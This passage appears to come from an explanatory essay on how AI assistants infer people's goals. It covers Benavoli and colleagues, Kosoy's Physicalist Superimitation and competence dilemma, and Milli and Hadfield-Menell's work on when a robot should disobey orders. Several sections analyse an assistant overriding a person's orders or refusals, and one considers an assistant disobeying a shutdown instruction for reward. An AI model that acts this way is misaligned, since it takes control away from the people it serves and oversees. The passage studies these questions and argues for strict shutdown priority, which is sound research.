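Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, an assistant can carry out a new plan, leave things as they are, or propose the plan and let the person decide. If the person never makes mistakes and asking her has no downside, an assistant that is unsure of her utilities always does best by letting her decide. An assistant that is certain of her utilities never does best by letting her decide if she makes random mistakes, because those mistakes can only make the result worse.

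The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant had learned from 30 of a person's noisy choices. When it used only its best estimate of her utilities, it never let her decide. They then tried three methods that also estimated how uncertain the assistant should be. The three gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that even an approximate measure of uncertainty is better than none.

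A person asked which option they prefer may not have an answer. The woman deciding whether to emigrate from a democracy thought that neither option was better. If forced to choose, she might weigh freedom against security slightly differently each time. Suppose staying is better by 3 for freedom and worse by 2 for security, and the weight she puts on freedom averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under Benavoli and colleagues' approximation, she would choose to stay about 84 per cent of the time and to leave otherwise. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function would interpret her inconsistent choices as carelessness, and might rely on her answers less. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they cannot compare the options, which standard methods of collecting preferences seldom allow.

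### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's 2023 proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, is the successor to PreDCA. The assistant starts with a range of hypotheses about the universe. Under each hypothesis, it identifies all the agents and works out which one is its user. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one. Otherwise, it infers the user's utility function. For each policy, it then averages the utility to the user identified under each remaining hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities, and chooses the policy with the highest average.

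The assistant infers the goal its user had before it began to influence her, so it has no incentive to make her easier to please. It still has access to her whole policy because it identifies her as a program.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this as the simplest version and suggests two more steps. The assistant could infer each possible user's beliefs, then use Nash bargaining between the possible users. The fallback if they did not agree would be the policy the assistant had already chosen by averaging, rather than doing nothing.

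Kosoy adds these steps because averaging does not allow acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate help each other because each expects the other to do the same. For example, suppose the user is equally likely to be Anna or Beth, and each woman also cares about what happens if the other is the user. Whichever woman is the user, the assistant can do something worth 3 to her and nothing to the other, or something worth 2 to both. Averaging counts only the actual user, so the assistant chooses the option worth 3, and each woman expects 1.5. If they bargain, the assistant always chooses the option worth 2 to both, and each expects 2.

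The result of bargaining from the averaging policy still depends on the units. Suppose three possible users had the three goals in the career example. In the original units, averaging chooses the mild plan, and bargaining keeps it because the bold plan is worse for two of them. If we divide the security values by ten, averaging chooses the bold plan, and bargaining keeps it because the mild plan is worse for the user who wants wealth. Kosoy's outline does not specify how to put the users' utilities in common units. The assistant in the outline also infers one utility function for each user, so the outline would still need a rule for cases where several fit the same user.

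The assistant may be unable to pursue part of what the user wants. The theory behind the proposal requires an agent's values to satisfy an odd constraint called the monotonicity principle. If the user thought it bad for certain computations to happen, such as ones that amounted to suffering, the assistant might ignore this. Kosoy suggested this might make little difference, because the assistant would have no strong reason to run such computations. She has since proposed a solution.

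### The competence dilemma

Kosoy describes a dilemma for an assistant that infers a person's goal from their behaviour. The assistant can presumably infer the goal almost perfectly only if the person's behaviour leaves nothing to improve. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the benefit of the assistant's greater competence.

Suppose a woman gets 90 of 100 equally important choices right, and an assistant pursues her inferred goal perfectly. If the inferred goal is wrong about four of the choices, the assistant gets 96 right and she is better off. If it is wrong about twelve, the assistant gets only 88 right. If she had got 99 right on her own, the assistant could do better only if the inferred goal were right about all 100.

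The dilemma concerns what we can guarantee, so an assistant may still be able to help in particular cases. The shopper who made two errors in twenty choices was not fully competent, but her real goal still fit her choices better than the alternatives did. The danger is that in other cases the observer might confidently choose a wrong goal that fits better than the real one.

Kosoy responds by giving the assistant some other advantage. In one version, the assistant has more actions and observations than the person, and each corresponds to one of hers, so her utility function also applies to the assistant's experiences. But the assistant could then have what appears to be the experience of someone enjoying herself without making the person enjoy anything.

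In another version, the assistant acts alongside the person, sees everything she sees and does, and pursues her utility function. Kosoy notes that nobody knows how to build an assistant that can observe so much. Because the utility function still depends on observations, the assistant might give her pleasant experiences that have little to do with what is really happening.

She prefers to give the assistant better computing hardware, so that it can think faster than the person it helps or do calculations the person can't. Even someone who chose as well as possible with their own abilities could then benefit. This seems closer to what people want from a capable assistant, but it doesn't make the inferred goal more accurate, and an assistant with better hardware would also be better at pursuing a wrong goal.

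### When to override an imperfect person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses the orders to learn what the person wants. They proved that a robot with a correct model of the person does best on average by pursuing the average of the goals she might have. This is never worse on average than following every order, and the two are equivalent only if the person never gives a wrong order.

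Suppose the robot has two options with equal stakes, and the person orders the right one 90 per cent of the time. The robot should disobey her only if, before the order, it was more than 90 per cent sure that the other option was better. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, it needs to have been more than 99 per cent sure.

As the robot learns the person's goal, it comes to obey only her correct orders. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually improve on her orders. But her mistakes also make her goal harder to learn, so the benefit takes longer to appear.

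These results can reverse if the robot's model leaves out some features of her goal. In simulations with ten actions at each step, Milli and colleagues found that such a robot could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features as well as the right ones still did better than pure obedience. It also obeyed more often at first, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

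The paper also describes a way for the robot to notice when it is missing features. A robot that chooses the goal that best explains a person's orders should nearly always agree with her first order, because one order is usually easy to explain. The robot therefore obeyed her for the first ten steps and checked how often it could explain each order individually. If it often could not, it continued to obey. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

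Kosoy's method considers every computable goal, but a practical version would have to search a much shorter list. If no goal on that list scored well, the assistant would have a similar reason to defer to the person.

Benavoli and colleagues want the person to be able to switch the assistant off, regardless of what it has inferred about her. Giving the assistant a bonus for following a shutdown instruction would not always be enough. If it could gain up to 10 points per task by disobeying, a bonus of 25 would outweigh the gain from two tasks but not from three. They therefore recommend giving the instruction strict priority, so that the assistant considers how well plans serve her goal only when choosing among plans that follow the instruction equally well. Strict priority suits a clear instruction such as "shut down". It is harder to apply to a rule such as "do not kill", because even driving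 to fetch coffee carries a small risk of killing someone.

### Harmless and dangerous disagreement

Some disagreements between candidate goals hardly matter. One candidate is the shopper's real goal, and another is the same goal with two of her past purchases as exceptions. The real goal leads by 2.3 bits, so if these are the only candidates, it has a probability of about 83 per cent. An assistant that averages over the two goals will correct both purchases. If she did want those exceptions, it gets only two of twenty choices wrong, because the goals agree about everything else she might buy.

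An absorbed error is a consistent mistake that the observer has included in the goal. Disagreement about such an error can do more harm because it affects new choices as well as old ones. The woman who wants to eat healthily accepted dessert at ten of her 100 meals. Suppose an assistant concludes that she wants dessert whenever it is offered, then orders her food through an app that offers dessert with every meal. It would buy her 100 desserts in the next 100 meals.

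The weights barely protect her here, because the goal with the dessert exception led by about 32 bits. If she started refusing dessert, the assistant would at first treat her refusals as mistakes. If it assumed that she gave wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, each refusal would provide about 3.2 bits of evidence for her real goal, so it would override the first ten and obey only from the eleventh. It could learn sooner if it also considered that she might have changed her mind or been mistaken before.

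Cautious rules can help only if the assistant still considers her real goal. An assistant that considered every goal within 40 bits of the best one would include it and see that the goals differ on dessert. It could then ask her, or leave those choices to her. But if every list of choices is equally likely, her real goal falls about 450 bits behind with 1,000 choices and the same habit, and the assistant would leave it out. With a simplicity prior, the two goals might tie however many meals the assistant has observed, which would give it a good reason to ask her before ordering any dessert.
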